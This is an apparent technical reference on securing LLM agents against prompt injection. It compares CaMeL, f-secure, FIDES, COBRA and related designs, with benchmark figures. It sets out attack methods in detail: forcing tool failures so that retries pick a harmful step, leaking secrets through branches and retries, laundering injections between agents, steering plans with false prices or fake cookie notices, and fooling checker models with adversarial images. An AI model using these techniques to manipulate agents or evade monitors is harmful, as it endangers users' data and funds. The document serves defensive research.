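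Held effects cause more trouble in open-ended work. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those with two or more kept 62%. On AgentDojo, the oracle increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them. The boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

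The benchmark didn't test the complete system. AgentDojo's tools exist only in memory, so the researchers connected the policy and oracle through an adapter that supplied each tool's name and arguments. The real boundary exposes only file operations and requests, which reveal less about what the agent is trying to do. An organisation considering Kairos should test it with its own agent inside the virtual machine.

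### Matching a design to an agent

Without attacks, the strict designs completed between 38% and 50% of AgentDojo tasks. They were tested with different models and labels, so their order within that range means little. Kairos avoids most of the loss in task completion, but makes it less certain which actions will be allowed.

Another problem arises when the labels are guesses. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers a classifier that gives two messages a 45% and a 25% chance of containing company secrets. A monitor with a 50% threshold for each message would let the agent send both to an outside service. Yet the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%, depending on how the two are related. The paper's monitor instead compares an upper bound on the combined risk with the threshold.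 The method assumes that attackers can't cause the classifier's errors, which is hard to justify when the attacker writes the text being classified.

The table assumes that the builder has already labelled the agent's sources. Some agents will need more than one row.

| Condition | Design | What the monitor blocks | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data is enough to choose every step | f-secure | Untrusted planner inputs | Tasks whose next step depends on strangers' text |
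| The request is enough to write the whole program, including its branches | CaMeL | Steps outside the program and calls that break a policy | Open-ended tasks |
| The program must also follow rules about order or required steps | CaMeL with CaMeLoT | Faulty programs, before they run | Some safe programs |
| The planner sometimes has to read untrusted text, but rarely has to act on it | FIDES | Consequential calls from an untrusted context | Tasks that follow instructions in a file |
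| The agent only summarises, or finishes risky work before reading | An early fence | Every use of the withdrawn tools | Any later step that needs those tools |
| The agent must send after reading, but only to known recipients | Agenra | Calls outside the permitted recipients and limits | Retries and unforeseen recipients |
| The builder can't modify the agent, or the agent runs its own scripts | Kairos | Effects that the policy or oracle refuses | Certainty about which effects get out |
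| Labels come from classifiers that attackers can't influence | Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor | Actions whose combined risk is too high | Safe actions, when the risk estimate is too cautious |

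## Closing the indirect channels into the plan

Untrusted content can change a plan even if the planner never reads it. An attacker can influence what the planner does next by controlling whether a step fails, a search returns anything useful, or a program skips a branch. A monitor that only labels and withholds text will miss this influence, which security researchers call an implicit flow because it passes through whether something happened rather than through copied data.

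f-secure is a good test case, since its planner reads only trusted data and its paper proves that untrusted content can't change the trace. The next two examples are this reference's own analysis of the design on paper. Wu and colleagues discuss neither.

### A step that keeps failing

Suppose a user asks the agent to send an accountant the figures from a supplier's spreadsheet. The planner can't read the spreadsheet and has two plausible next steps. It proposes step A, converting the file to a plain table, with probability 0.7. It proposes step B, emailing the original file to the accountant, with probability 0.3. If both steps work, these are also the probabilities that each step enters the trace.

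Now the supplier corrupts the file so that the converter always fails. In f-secure, a failed step never enters the trace. The monitor calls the planner again with the same input as before, so the planner again proposes A with probability 0.7. This continues until B comes up:

Pr[B enters the trace] = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7) = 1

B now runs every time instead of three times in ten, and the accountant receives a file that the supplier has tampered with. f-secure lets the user limit how many steps the planner generates. If retries count towards that limit, B becomes less certain:

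| Converter | Attempts allowed | A recorded | B recorded | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Any number | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fails | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fails | 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fails | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Fails | Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker can only promote steps that the planner might have proposed anyway, and a planner that has read only trusted text will almost never propose sending files to a stranger. But if retries are unlimited, the attacker can count on even a rare mistake. For example, if the planner proposes a harmful step once in a thousand tries and the attacker can make every other step fail, the planner will propose the harmful one after about a thousand tries.

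### A search full of the attacker's emails

In the budget task, two newer emails from the attacker can displace one coworker's budget from the search results, and three displace both. The monitor correctly labels all three emails as untrusted and withholds them, so the planner receives only the reference {Data_output: 1}.

The planner's next step is hard to predict. The prompt template instructs it to use a reference when the data isn't loaded, so it may use a separate model to look for budgets over $1,000 in the three emails. It can't read the answer, which is untrusted, but it can include the answer by reference in an email to the manager. The attacker would then have written part of that email. In the original run, the planner wrote the email to the manager itself from a coworker's figure, so the two traces would differ.

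### Where the proof breaks

The f-secure proof shows that untrusted data can't change how likely the planner is to propose a given step. That remains true when the converter fails, because the planner proposes A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 on every attempt. The proof then treats a proposed step as a recorded one. According to the proof, a tool can't alter the trace because only the monitor can add a step. But the monitor adds a step only if the step succeeds, and here the supplier's file determines whether it does.

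The crowded search breaks the other assumption, that the same trusted data always produces the same trusted outputs. The join rule can't prevent this because it tracks what went into a result and can't record what the search left out.

Wu and colleagues exclude availability attacks from their threat model, and this exclusion might cover both examples, but the theorem has no matching exception. The corrupted spreadsheet also replaces one step with another, which goes beyond making a tool unavailable.

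Confirmation messages, which f-secure labels trusted, can also carry information from an attacker to the planner. In the printed code, the file merger returns one fixed message on success and another on failure. It opens both files as text, so a *medical.txt* containing invalid characters should make it fail. The attacker would then choose which message the planner reads, passing it one bit under a trusted label. The deletion tool seems to avoid this by accident, because its code reports success without checking whether the deletion worked. The message therefore gives the planner no information, but it could mislead the user.

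### Untaken branches and retry loops in CaMeL

Fixing the whole program in advance doesn't remove implicit flows. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two in CaMeL, whose interpreter labels values as it runs a program.

CaMeL catches the simple case. If a program sends an email inside a branch that tests the user's bank balance, CaMeL treats the call as dependent on the balance and refuses it. The problem arises when the branch changes a variable, because CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the assignment actually runs. A program can exploit this as follows:

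1. Set *tmp* and *rich* to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send the attacker an email.

When the balance is above the threshold, the second line gives *tmp* a secret label. The condition in the third line is then false, so the program skips the assignment and *rich* keeps its public label. Because the condition in the fourth line is public, CaMeL allows the email. When the balance is lower, no email goes out, so the attacker learns whether the balance is above the threshold. Garby and colleagues trace the example to work by Fenton in 1974.

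An attacker doesn't normally write CaMeL's programs, and the privileged model is unlikely to write this one by chance. But ordinary code often contains a simpler version. A budget program might set *over_limit* to false and change it to true if any email reports more than $1,000. If none does, *over_limit* keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on every email.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a string literal. This is an ordinary labelling error rather than an implicit flow, but it may matter more in practice because programs often build messages this way.

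The other implicit flow comes from the retry loop, which is ordinary Python outside the tracked interpreter. When a program fails, the loop requests another from the privileged model. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may release one bit. Most information-flow systems allow one bit per run. In CaMeL, however, each attempt starts without labels from the previous one and can reveal a different bit, so fourteen attempts would be enough to extract a four-digit code. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the privileged model, but this provides no formal guarantee.

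### Untrusted text in another agent's request

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this "boundary laundering" in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They built a system of three agents, each running GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL with no tool policies. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and put the summary into its request to a notification agent.

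The database contained an injection, which didn't affect the first two agents' programs because their planners never read the data. The notification agent's planner did read it, as part of what looked like a trusted request, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The system as a whole therefore lacked control-flow integrity, even though each agent had it on its own. The paper shows that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, this failure is possible in any such hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

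The attack may be less common than this result suggests. On MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0% by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, and the data keeps its labels. Agents completed fewer tasks with this protocol, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

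### Labels on the whole agent program

Garby and colleagues address the leaks in CaMeL with the LLMbda calculus, the formal language for agent programs introduced earlier. Every value has a label, and so does the program's current position. If a program reaches a point by testing an untrusted value, anything it computes there is untrusted too.

A conversation with the model also has a label, the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to the model. Any code the model replies with runs under that label. Code written after the model has read a stranger's email can therefore produce only untrusted values, unless something endorsed the email first.

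Two commands keep conversations separate. *Fork* makes a temporary copy of the conversation for one subtask and discards it afterwards, and *clear* empties a conversation. To create a quarantined model, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks its question there. The answer comes back with an untrusted label, and the email never enters the main conversation. A program can thus separate the planner from the reader in a few lines of code, whereas CaMeL builds the separation into its architecture.

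To handle untaken branches, the language stops the run if a program tries to write to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. In one example, a program prompts the model to set *x* to true only if a secret value is true. Labelling the conversation secret would be correct when the value is true, but when it is false, the program would skip the branch and the conversation would stay public, which is the flaw in CaMeL's variables.

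Endorsement requires an explicit command, *endorse*, so a reviewer can find every use of it in a program. For example, an agent might have a quarantined model sort an email into one of eight categories, map the answer to a fixed list and endorse the result as a subject line, so that the attacker controls at most three bits.

Code that runs under an untrusted label can't use *endorse* to make its own results trusted, but a chain of endorsements can get around this. If a program mistakenly endorses an attacker's text and passes it to the model that writes code, the new code runs as trusted and can endorse anything. Garby and colleagues describe a restricted *endorse* that blocks such chains, but they don't formally prove its guarantees.

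### What the theorem allows

The main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It compares two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in data that a given observer may not see. For integrity, the observer sees only trusted results, and the inputs differ only in untrusted content. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of the visible result x in the two runs. According to the theorem, some ω satisfies

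μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, with Σ ω(x) ≤ 1

The values of μ may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the run never ends or stops with an error, for example because it broke a policy.

Untrusted content may stop a run, but it can't replace one trusted result with another. In the spreadsheet example, A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 when the converter works, and 0 and 0.3 when it is broken and the program makes only one attempt. Setting ω to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B covers both cases, so the theorem would allow this behaviour. With two attempts, ω would have to be at least 0.7 for A and 0.51 for B, which add up to 1.21. Because this total exceeds 1, the theorem would not allow even one retry if the program labels the chosen step as trusted.

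If a program always finishes, the theorem requires the visible probabilities to be exactly equal. Otherwise, their difference has an upper bound. Writing stop(μ) for the shortfall in μ,

½ Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)| ≤ (stop(μ) + stop(ν)) / 2

For the broken converter with one attempt, both sides equal 0.35. A program that rarely stops therefore leaks very little per run. But someone who can restart it and see whether it stops may learn more each time. The theorem also compares only final results, so it doesn't cover what an observer learns from how long a run takes.

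Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee, but a second theorem shows that it can't expose secrets. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both theorems. They apply to every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. The f-secure proof covers only one fixed design and has the gaps described above. Garby and colleagues also proved that their interpreter follows the language's rules. The proofs assume that all data sources are inside the program, which isn't true of a real mailbox.

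### Remedies and their costs

A builder can start by labelling status messages. A confirmation or error should get the join of the labels of everything the tool read, including a file's contents as well as its name. A retry should be labelled the same way, because calling the planner again reveals that the last step failed. With these labels, the planner often has to work without knowing whether a step succeeded. In the file-merging task, it would have to plan the email to the doctor without knowing whether *integrated.txt* exists.

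Capping retries limits how far an attacker can shift the probabilities, but in the table even two attempts raise the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.51. It is safer to repeat the same step a few times and end the task if it keeps failing. The attacker can then stop the task but can't switch the agent to B. This is probably the easiest fix for an existing agent. The drawback is that a mistake the planner could have corrected, such as a wrong parameter, now ends the task. The cap should also cover restarts by a user or server.

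Fixed-form errors replace a tool's own message with one of n codes, so each error carries at most log₂ n bits. Five errors from a set of four codes carry at most ten bits, which is too few for an attacker to fit in an instruction. But the planner loses details that would help it fix the step, such as the name of a missing column. If the monitor checks the planner's own parameters before the tool opens any untrusted data, it can still return full details about mistakes in those parameters.

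None of this helps with the crowded search. Searching trusted senders separately, as suggested earlier, does help, but the builder needs a list of those senders before the search runs.

Tracking the whole agent program also covers the retry loop and the hand-offs between agents, but it requires the most rebuilding, as Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, shows. If Randori repaired its plan after errors on real data, those errors could make the next plan untrusted. It therefore tests its plan on mock data, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. Once the plan runs without errors or the test attempts run out, the model writes a final version and the agent runs it once on the real account. The test errors contain nothing from real files, and there is no retry that could repeat a payment.

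The drawback is that a problem that appears only in the real data ends the run. Practice runs don't raise label errors, so the agent may first break a policy while working on the real account. Models also make mistakes when writing code in the language because they weren't trained on it. Even so, Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off.

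## Protecting an unchanged plan from false data

Many tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, even after a builder has closed the indirect channels. A plan may take a price, an address or an item number from a page that an attacker can edit. The agent can then follow the plan exactly as written and still do what the attacker wants.

### An order at the wrong price

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain printer cartridge from an online marketplace if it costs at most $50, and otherwise to ask the office manager. The planner writes this program before the agent opens any page:

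1. Open the cartridge's page.
2. Have the quarantined model read the price, p, and the item number.
3. If p ≤ 50, order one unit of that item. Otherwise, ask the manager for approval.

The attacker is a seller who can edit the description on the page. The seller can't add a step to the program, but can still cause harm in three ways:

- *A false argument.* The cartridge really costs $45, but the description gives the item number of a $300 printer. The agent takes the right branch and orders the wrong item.
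- *A corrupted answer.* The page shows the true price of $80, but a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model report $45.
- *Branch steering.* The program receives a price of $45 for an $80 cartridge, so the agent places the order when it should have asked the manager.

These can overlap, as they do here, where the corrupted answer causes the steering. But steering doesn't need an injected instruction. A banner advertising the cartridge at $45 could mislead even a model that reads the page faithfully.

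Control-flow integrity only requires the agent to stay within the plan, which allows two traces:

Π = {open → read → order, open → read → ask}

The agent would ask the manager for approval if it read the true price of $80, but it places the order when it reads the false price of $45. Both traces belong to Π, so control-flow integrity holds even though the user pays $80 without approval. Limiting the model's answer to a number doesn't prevent this, because 45 is a valid number.

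Dongol models a corrupted answer as a separate kind of injection, in which the attacker chooses how the quarantined model answers. The answer may depend on anything in the question, including secrets, so a builder should put as little as possible in the question. If the question included a confidential budget, for example, a corrupted answer could make the order depend on that budget, and the seller would learn something about the budget from whether the order arrived.

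### Planning for a screen in advance

Steering is a bigger problem for computer-use agents, which normally look at a screenshot before every click or keystroke. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write the whole program first, with a branch for each screen state it expects.

In the Observe-Verify-Act method, a quarantined model that can read images describes the screen. A second quarantined call checks that description against a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then takes the matching branch and clicks at coordinates that the image model supplies.

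These programs average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About 24 of the branches depend on a quarantined model's output, compared with about two in AgentDojo, and false data could change which path the agent takes at any of them.

Foerster and colleagues define branch steering as manipulating what the agent observes so that it takes a valid branch of the approved plan that serves the attacker. They also use the term for attacks that make the agent click in the wrong place, which would count as false arguments in the cartridge example.

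#### Success rates and token costs

They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures give the isolated agent several attempts and the ordinary agent one. The numbers of completed tasks were:

| Task set | Ordinary agent, one attempt | Isolated agent, one attempt | Isolated agent, several attempts |
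|---|---|---|---|
| All 339 automatically scored tasks, with UI-TARS | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |
| The 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |

UI-TARS is a small open model for operating a screen. In the isolated version, it only reads the screen, while a larger model writes the plan. With one attempt each, the isolated version completed nine fewer tasks than the version without isolation. The 19% gain also includes 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successes by default. The Claude baseline was weak because the researchers stopped it after 15 steps. It scored 37.7%, compared with a published score of 58.1% at 50 steps.

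The researchers also built a version based on FIDES. Because FIDES hides results from its planner, the planner couldn't choose a branch, so they let it read yes-or-no answers. They limited the number of steps and how often it could query the same variable. On 60 tasks that UI-TARS could complete alone, the FIDES version completed 20 in one attempt and 40 in five, while the CaMeL version completed 25 and 39.

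The two versions differed much more in token use and cost. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because its planner reread the full history at every step. (The paper's text describes these multiples as added tokens, but its token counts show that they are totals.) For five attempts at each of 17 tasks, commercial model charges were $5.40 for the CaMeL version and $76.07 for the FIDES version.

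### A fake cookie notice

Foerster and colleagues attacked a routine in most browsing plans that finds the cookie notice and closes it. The attacker buys a banner advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks there and lands on the attacker's site. The plan already included clicking on a cookie notice, so the attack does not violate control-flow integrity.

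An attacker can send the agent to another site with a single false answer. Redirecting a bank transfer is harder, according to the paper, because the plan must already include a transfer and the attacker has to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. The cartridge plan is easier to exploit because one false price is enough to make the agent place the order.

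The researchers tried two checks that use additional models. In DOM Consistency, a second model compares the first model's answer with the page's DOM, the structured record of its elements. Multi-Modal Consensus adds a model from another company, which compares the answer with the screenshot. If either check raises an alarm, the agent stops.

DOM Consistency flagged six of ten attacks that used plain image advertisements. An attacker whose advertisement carries its own code can evade this check by replacing the "Advertisement" label in the DOM with a cookie notice. Multi-Modal Consensus flagged five of ten attacks of this kind. On 17 harmless tasks, DOM Consistency raised false alarms on four and Multi-Modal Consensus on three. These samples are small, but checks that miss about half the attacks are inadequate. Multi-Modal Consensus also raised total token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended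 agent.

A second attack altered the pixels of a banner on a medicines website. UI-TARS then clicked on a particular drug instead of the natural products database the user wanted, and gave a plausible reason. The page looked normal except for what seemed to be random noise in the banner. Multi-Modal Consensus missed the attack even when set to tolerate many false alarms. The researchers used the model's internal calculations to design the banner and demonstrated it on one page, so the result does not show how often the check would fail against attackers without access to those calculations.

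### Limits for each branch

COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues published in October 2026, limits what the agent can do on each branch. The attacker in its threat model controls content such as advertisements, reviews, listings and messages, and may run a malicious tool server. This attacker knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it. Foerster and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who can roughly predict the plan, because planners tend to solve similar tasks in similar ways.

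COBRA works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved. If the request lacks a security-critical value and the plan has no authorised source for it, COBRA asks the user.
2. Ordinary code identifies the branches. The planner then sets the permitted sites, operations and values for each one, before the agent has read anything untrusted.
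3. During execution, the quarantined model returns each value in a declared type or reports that it can't find it. Ordinary code evaluates the branch condition.
4. The Branch Resolution Hub, a part of the monitor, applies the limits for the chosen branch along with those of any enclosing branches. It removes them when the agent leaves the branch.
5. Two proxies check outgoing web requests and tool calls against the current limits. The tool calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to agents.

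In the cartridge example, the order branch could limit the total to $50. The false price would still lead the agent to that branch, but the proxy would block a checkout request for $80. An attacker could still steer the agent in the other direction by making a $45 cartridge appear to cost $80. The agent would then ask the manager, which breaks no limit. COBRA therefore seems to fall short of the definition of data-flow integrity in its own paper, which also covers the choice of branch.

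#### What the tests show

None of the 199 attacks in STEER-Bench, the authors' own benchmark, succeeded against COBRA. When they switched off the component that each attack targeted, 87.6% succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of the plain dual-model agent's performance on harmless tasks and wrongly blocked actions in four of 138 harmless runs. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force, and COBRA is designed to block those actions. The score might therefore miss harm that the planner's limits were too loose to prevent.

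Tests on other benchmarks show the limits of this protection more clearly. WASP contains 21 attacks on agents using GitLab and Reddit. Without approved descriptions of these sites, COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted. It blocked the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that misused the same site succeeded. With the descriptions, it blocked all 19 of these attacks. The other two depended on the wording of a permitted comment, which COBRA doesn't check. On MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools, it blocked 1,210 of 1,223 attacks. The remaining 13 used the same tool and arguments as the legitimate task, while the server secretly did something else.

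Websites rarely publish the descriptions COBRA needs. Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that explores a site and drafts these descriptions. Its drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. A person still has to review each draft, and the user has to approve the final version.

Whether COBRA outperforms ordinary agents depends on which models it uses. On 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, COBRA completed 36.8% with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone. Much of that gain probably comes from adding GPT-5. With the same model in both roles, COBRA did worse than an ordinary agent, completing 38.8% rather than 51.0% with Claude Sonnet 5, and 25.5% rather than 42.1% with Kimi K2.5. The sites in these tasks had no approved descriptions, so the results don't show how many tasks the stricter checks would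 block.

COBRA also can't check a value that never appears in a request. For example, some checkout requests list item identifiers but no total. The proxy would then have no $80 figure to check, and the cartridge attack could succeed. Changes to local files also bypass both proxies, as does email that a desktop program sends directly.

### Steering a group of agents

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues introduced Multi-CaMeL, a protocol that gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter enforces the separation by blocking agents from sending each other any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

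The security proof starts with the coordinator's program and replaces each call to another agent with that agent's program. Repeating this produces one plan for the whole system. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine this plan, so the system has control-flow integrity. The proof covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from only one other. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies created by branches that the program doesn't take.

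Multi-CaMeL still permits branch steering. In the cartridge example, the coordinator might instruct a purchasing agent to place the order if the price is low, and a messaging agent to contact the manager if it is high. Both instructions are trusted, but a false price determines which one the coordinator sends. Because the price keeps its label, a policy on purchases could still block the order. The experiments used no such policies, so the protocol's 0.0% attack success rate is little evidence of how well it resists steering.

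False data can also mislead a fixed plan without an attack. AssetOpsBench tests groups of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones. The coordinator had written its program before seeing the reply, so it sometimes used the wrong data without noticing.

On this benchmark, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

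### Whether steering breaks the guarantee

Foerster et al. and Peters-Gill et al. treat steering as outside what control-flow integrity guarantees, though Peters-Gill et al. acknowledge that it would violate the stricter noninterference property of Garby et al. Zingrillo et al. count steering as a breach of data-flow integrity and argue that computer-use agents need both guarantees.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes a further property, judgment integrity. An agent's decision may depend on task-relevant parts of untrusted data, but manipulating irrelevant parts must not change the decision. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to report a price of $45 violates this property. A false number in the price field is harder to classify, because the price is relevant to the task.

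The dispute is mostly about terms, since there is broad agreement on how the attack works. It still matters to anyone comparing systems, because an agent with perfect control-flow integrity could place the $80 order. But, as with the invoices, forbidding all influence from the page would make the task impossible. A more useful requirement is that the agent must get approval before placing any order for which the amount charged exceeds $50.

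### Checks the attacker can't influence

The most direct way to enforce that requirement is a policy on the order's arguments. The user supplies the item number, and the monitor checks the total in the checkout request. This prevents both the use of the false item number and the unauthorised $80 purchase, whatever the quarantined model reports. If the request doesn't include a total, the builder needs either a payment tool that enforces a maximum or a step that asks the user to confirm the final amount.

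A second source helps if the attacker can't change it. The screenshot and the DOM come from the same page, so a seller who can edit the page may be able to falsify both. A price list the office agreed with its supplier would be a better comparison, provided the agent gets it through a separate, authenticated channel.

Narrow value types also help, especially if the monitor limits the range. If past invoices show that the cartridge costs between $70 and $90, code can reject a reported price of $45. Every accepted price then sends the purchase to the manager, so the seller can't steer the agent into ordering. A range of $40 to $90 would still let the seller do so. In the cookie attack, some plans avoided the trap by searching only for buttons, because a plain image advertisement can't contain a real button.

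Using another model to judge whether the price looks genuine adds a component that the seller can attack, because that model also has to read the page. The second model may add little protection, since an attacker can look for pages that fool both. If each model misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when their errors are independent, but up to 10% when the attacker targets both.

COBRA's planner is also a model, but it sets the limits before reading any untrusted content. It may set a bad limit, but the seller's page can't cause that. A builder who still wants a model to check untrusted pages should let it stop actions but never approve one that the monitor's rules forbid. An attacker who fools this model then gains nothing beyond what the rules already allow, though false alarms will interrupt some harmless tasks.

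## Letting the plan change when the task requires it

Sometimes an agent can't know the right steps until it has read something untrusted, even if nobody is attacking it. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by researchers at NVIDIA, give several examples:

- A user asks for last week's sales from a billing service. The planned request returns error 410, which means that the service has retired that address. The agent has to find the new address and change how it reads the reply.
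- A developer asks an agent to fix failing tests. The failure log may point to an off-by-one mistake or to a timing conflict between processes, and each repair can produce a new failure.
- A service crashes only in production. The evidence is in a log file that the agent has no permission to read, and that log determines which code files it must change next.

A planner could write a branch for the retired address in advance, but it can't list every failure that might turn up during debugging. More branches also give an attacker more chances to steer the agent.

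Fixed permissions cause similar trouble, because the same rule can be too strict for one request and too loose for another. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's policy allows a payment only if the recipient came from the user and is allowed to see the details of the tool call. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the recipient's details came from the email. If the user asks it to repay Joe for a bouquet from a certain shop, the policy accepts Joe as the recipient but doesn't check the amount, so a false price on a web page could inflate the payment.

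Xiang and colleagues argue that plans and permissions often have to change during a task. They also argue that learned models have to make some security decisions, but only on narrow, structured inputs, and that people have to settle ambiguous cases, such as which emails count as "urgent".

Chaowei Xiao co-authored both this paper and the 2024 paper on f-secure, whose planner never reads untrusted text. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the newer paper covers only general-purpose agents with full autonomy and excludes agents with predefined workflows, where f-secure's strictness does the least harm.

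### AgentDyn: tasks that change as the agent works

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require dynamic planning. Xiang and colleagues cite the same count for tasks that need replanning or a policy update, but this is not independent confirmation, because Xiao is an author of both papers. The FIDES researchers put 20 tasks in their data-dependent group, probably because they included tasks whose branches a planner could write in advance. By either count, a defence can score well on AgentDojo while handling replanning badly.

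AgentDyn has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. They average 7.1 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to act on. For example, a bank may hold a payment of more than $500 until the agent enters a one-time password from the user's inbox. In another task, a code repository rejects an upload, and the error message lists two options, fetching the latest version first or forcing an overwrite. Forcing an overwrite could destroy a colleague's work, so it would not be safe for the agent to follow every helpful message.

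Li and colleagues tested CaMeL along with two systems designed to adapt. Progent controls which tools the agent may use and has a model update those permissions during the task. DRIFT derives constraints from an initial plan, then has a model judge departures from it. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without attacks, followed by the attack success rate:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
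|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 37.8% | 51.7%, 20.6% | 60.0%, 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Progent | 6.7%, 1.7% | 25.0%, 1.6% | 13.3%, 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0%, 0.8% | 36.7%, 1.1% | 33.3%, 3.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's scores of zero to its fixed program. Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions for so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better but still relied too heavily on its first plan.

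CaMeL scored zero partly because the researchers made every task in the benchmark depend on an instruction that CaMeL's planner can't see. Missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for injection defences, leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. The zeros show that CaMeL can't handle this kind of task, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often real users ask for one.

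The security figures are harder to use because, even with no defence, the standard attack succeeded in only 0.9% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. They also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, because agents had often stopped to ask when a task took an unexpected turn, so the benchmark doesn't show how much a user's help would have improved the results.

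### When the user asks the agent to follow a file

In the hardest version of the problem, the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a file that someone else wrote. AgentDojo includes such tasks, and four designs described earlier all fail at the same step, acting on the file's instructions. f-secure's planner never receives the file, and CaMeL writes its whole program before opening it. FIDES and the LLMbda calculus let a model plan from the file, but the resulting calls are untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted data rejects them.

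This comparison is based on the designs' rules, not on a side-by-side test. In each design, the agent can carry out the file's consequential instructions only if someone decides to trust the file or approves the resulting actions. Better labelling wouldn't remove the need for that decision, because the user has given the file's author some authority over the agent, and a label on the file can't show how much authority the user meant to give.

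### Whether a model may approve a change

In a February 2026 paper, Bhattarai and Vu argue that authorisation, which determines the actions and data flows an agent is allowed, must be enforced deterministically outside any model. Xiang and colleagues' paper appeared a month later. The two papers agree on a good deal, although they seem opposed.

In Trinity, the architecture that Bhattarai and Vu propose, a model with few privileges reads untrusted documents and suggests actions from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks each suggestion against a policy. An injection can change what the model suggests, but it can't get a forbidden action past the check. The agent can therefore change its plan, but reading a document doesn't widen its permissions.

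Bhattarai and Vu's theorem against learned filters applies to models that read the same mixed stream of text as the agent. It doesn't directly cover the judge that Xiang and colleagues propose, which never sees the raw email or web page. In the billing example, this judge would see a structured record of the task and a proposed change from one address to another. But the new address may have come from an attacker's page, in which case the attacker wrote part of what the judge reads.

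The papers conflict over whether a model may widen an agent's permissions, and over how much failure is acceptable. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to stop easy attacks and make successful ones take a lot of effort. Bhattarai and Vu object that even a 5% attack success rate isn't reassuring when one success can expose credentials.

Many of the examples don't require a choice between these views. A person can write a rule that is somewhat wider than the original plan and let the agent replan within it. The following rules are illustrations and come from neither paper:

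| Change the agent proposes | A rule that needs no model | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new address at the billing service | Allow read-only requests to that service | Whether the new address gives the right figures |
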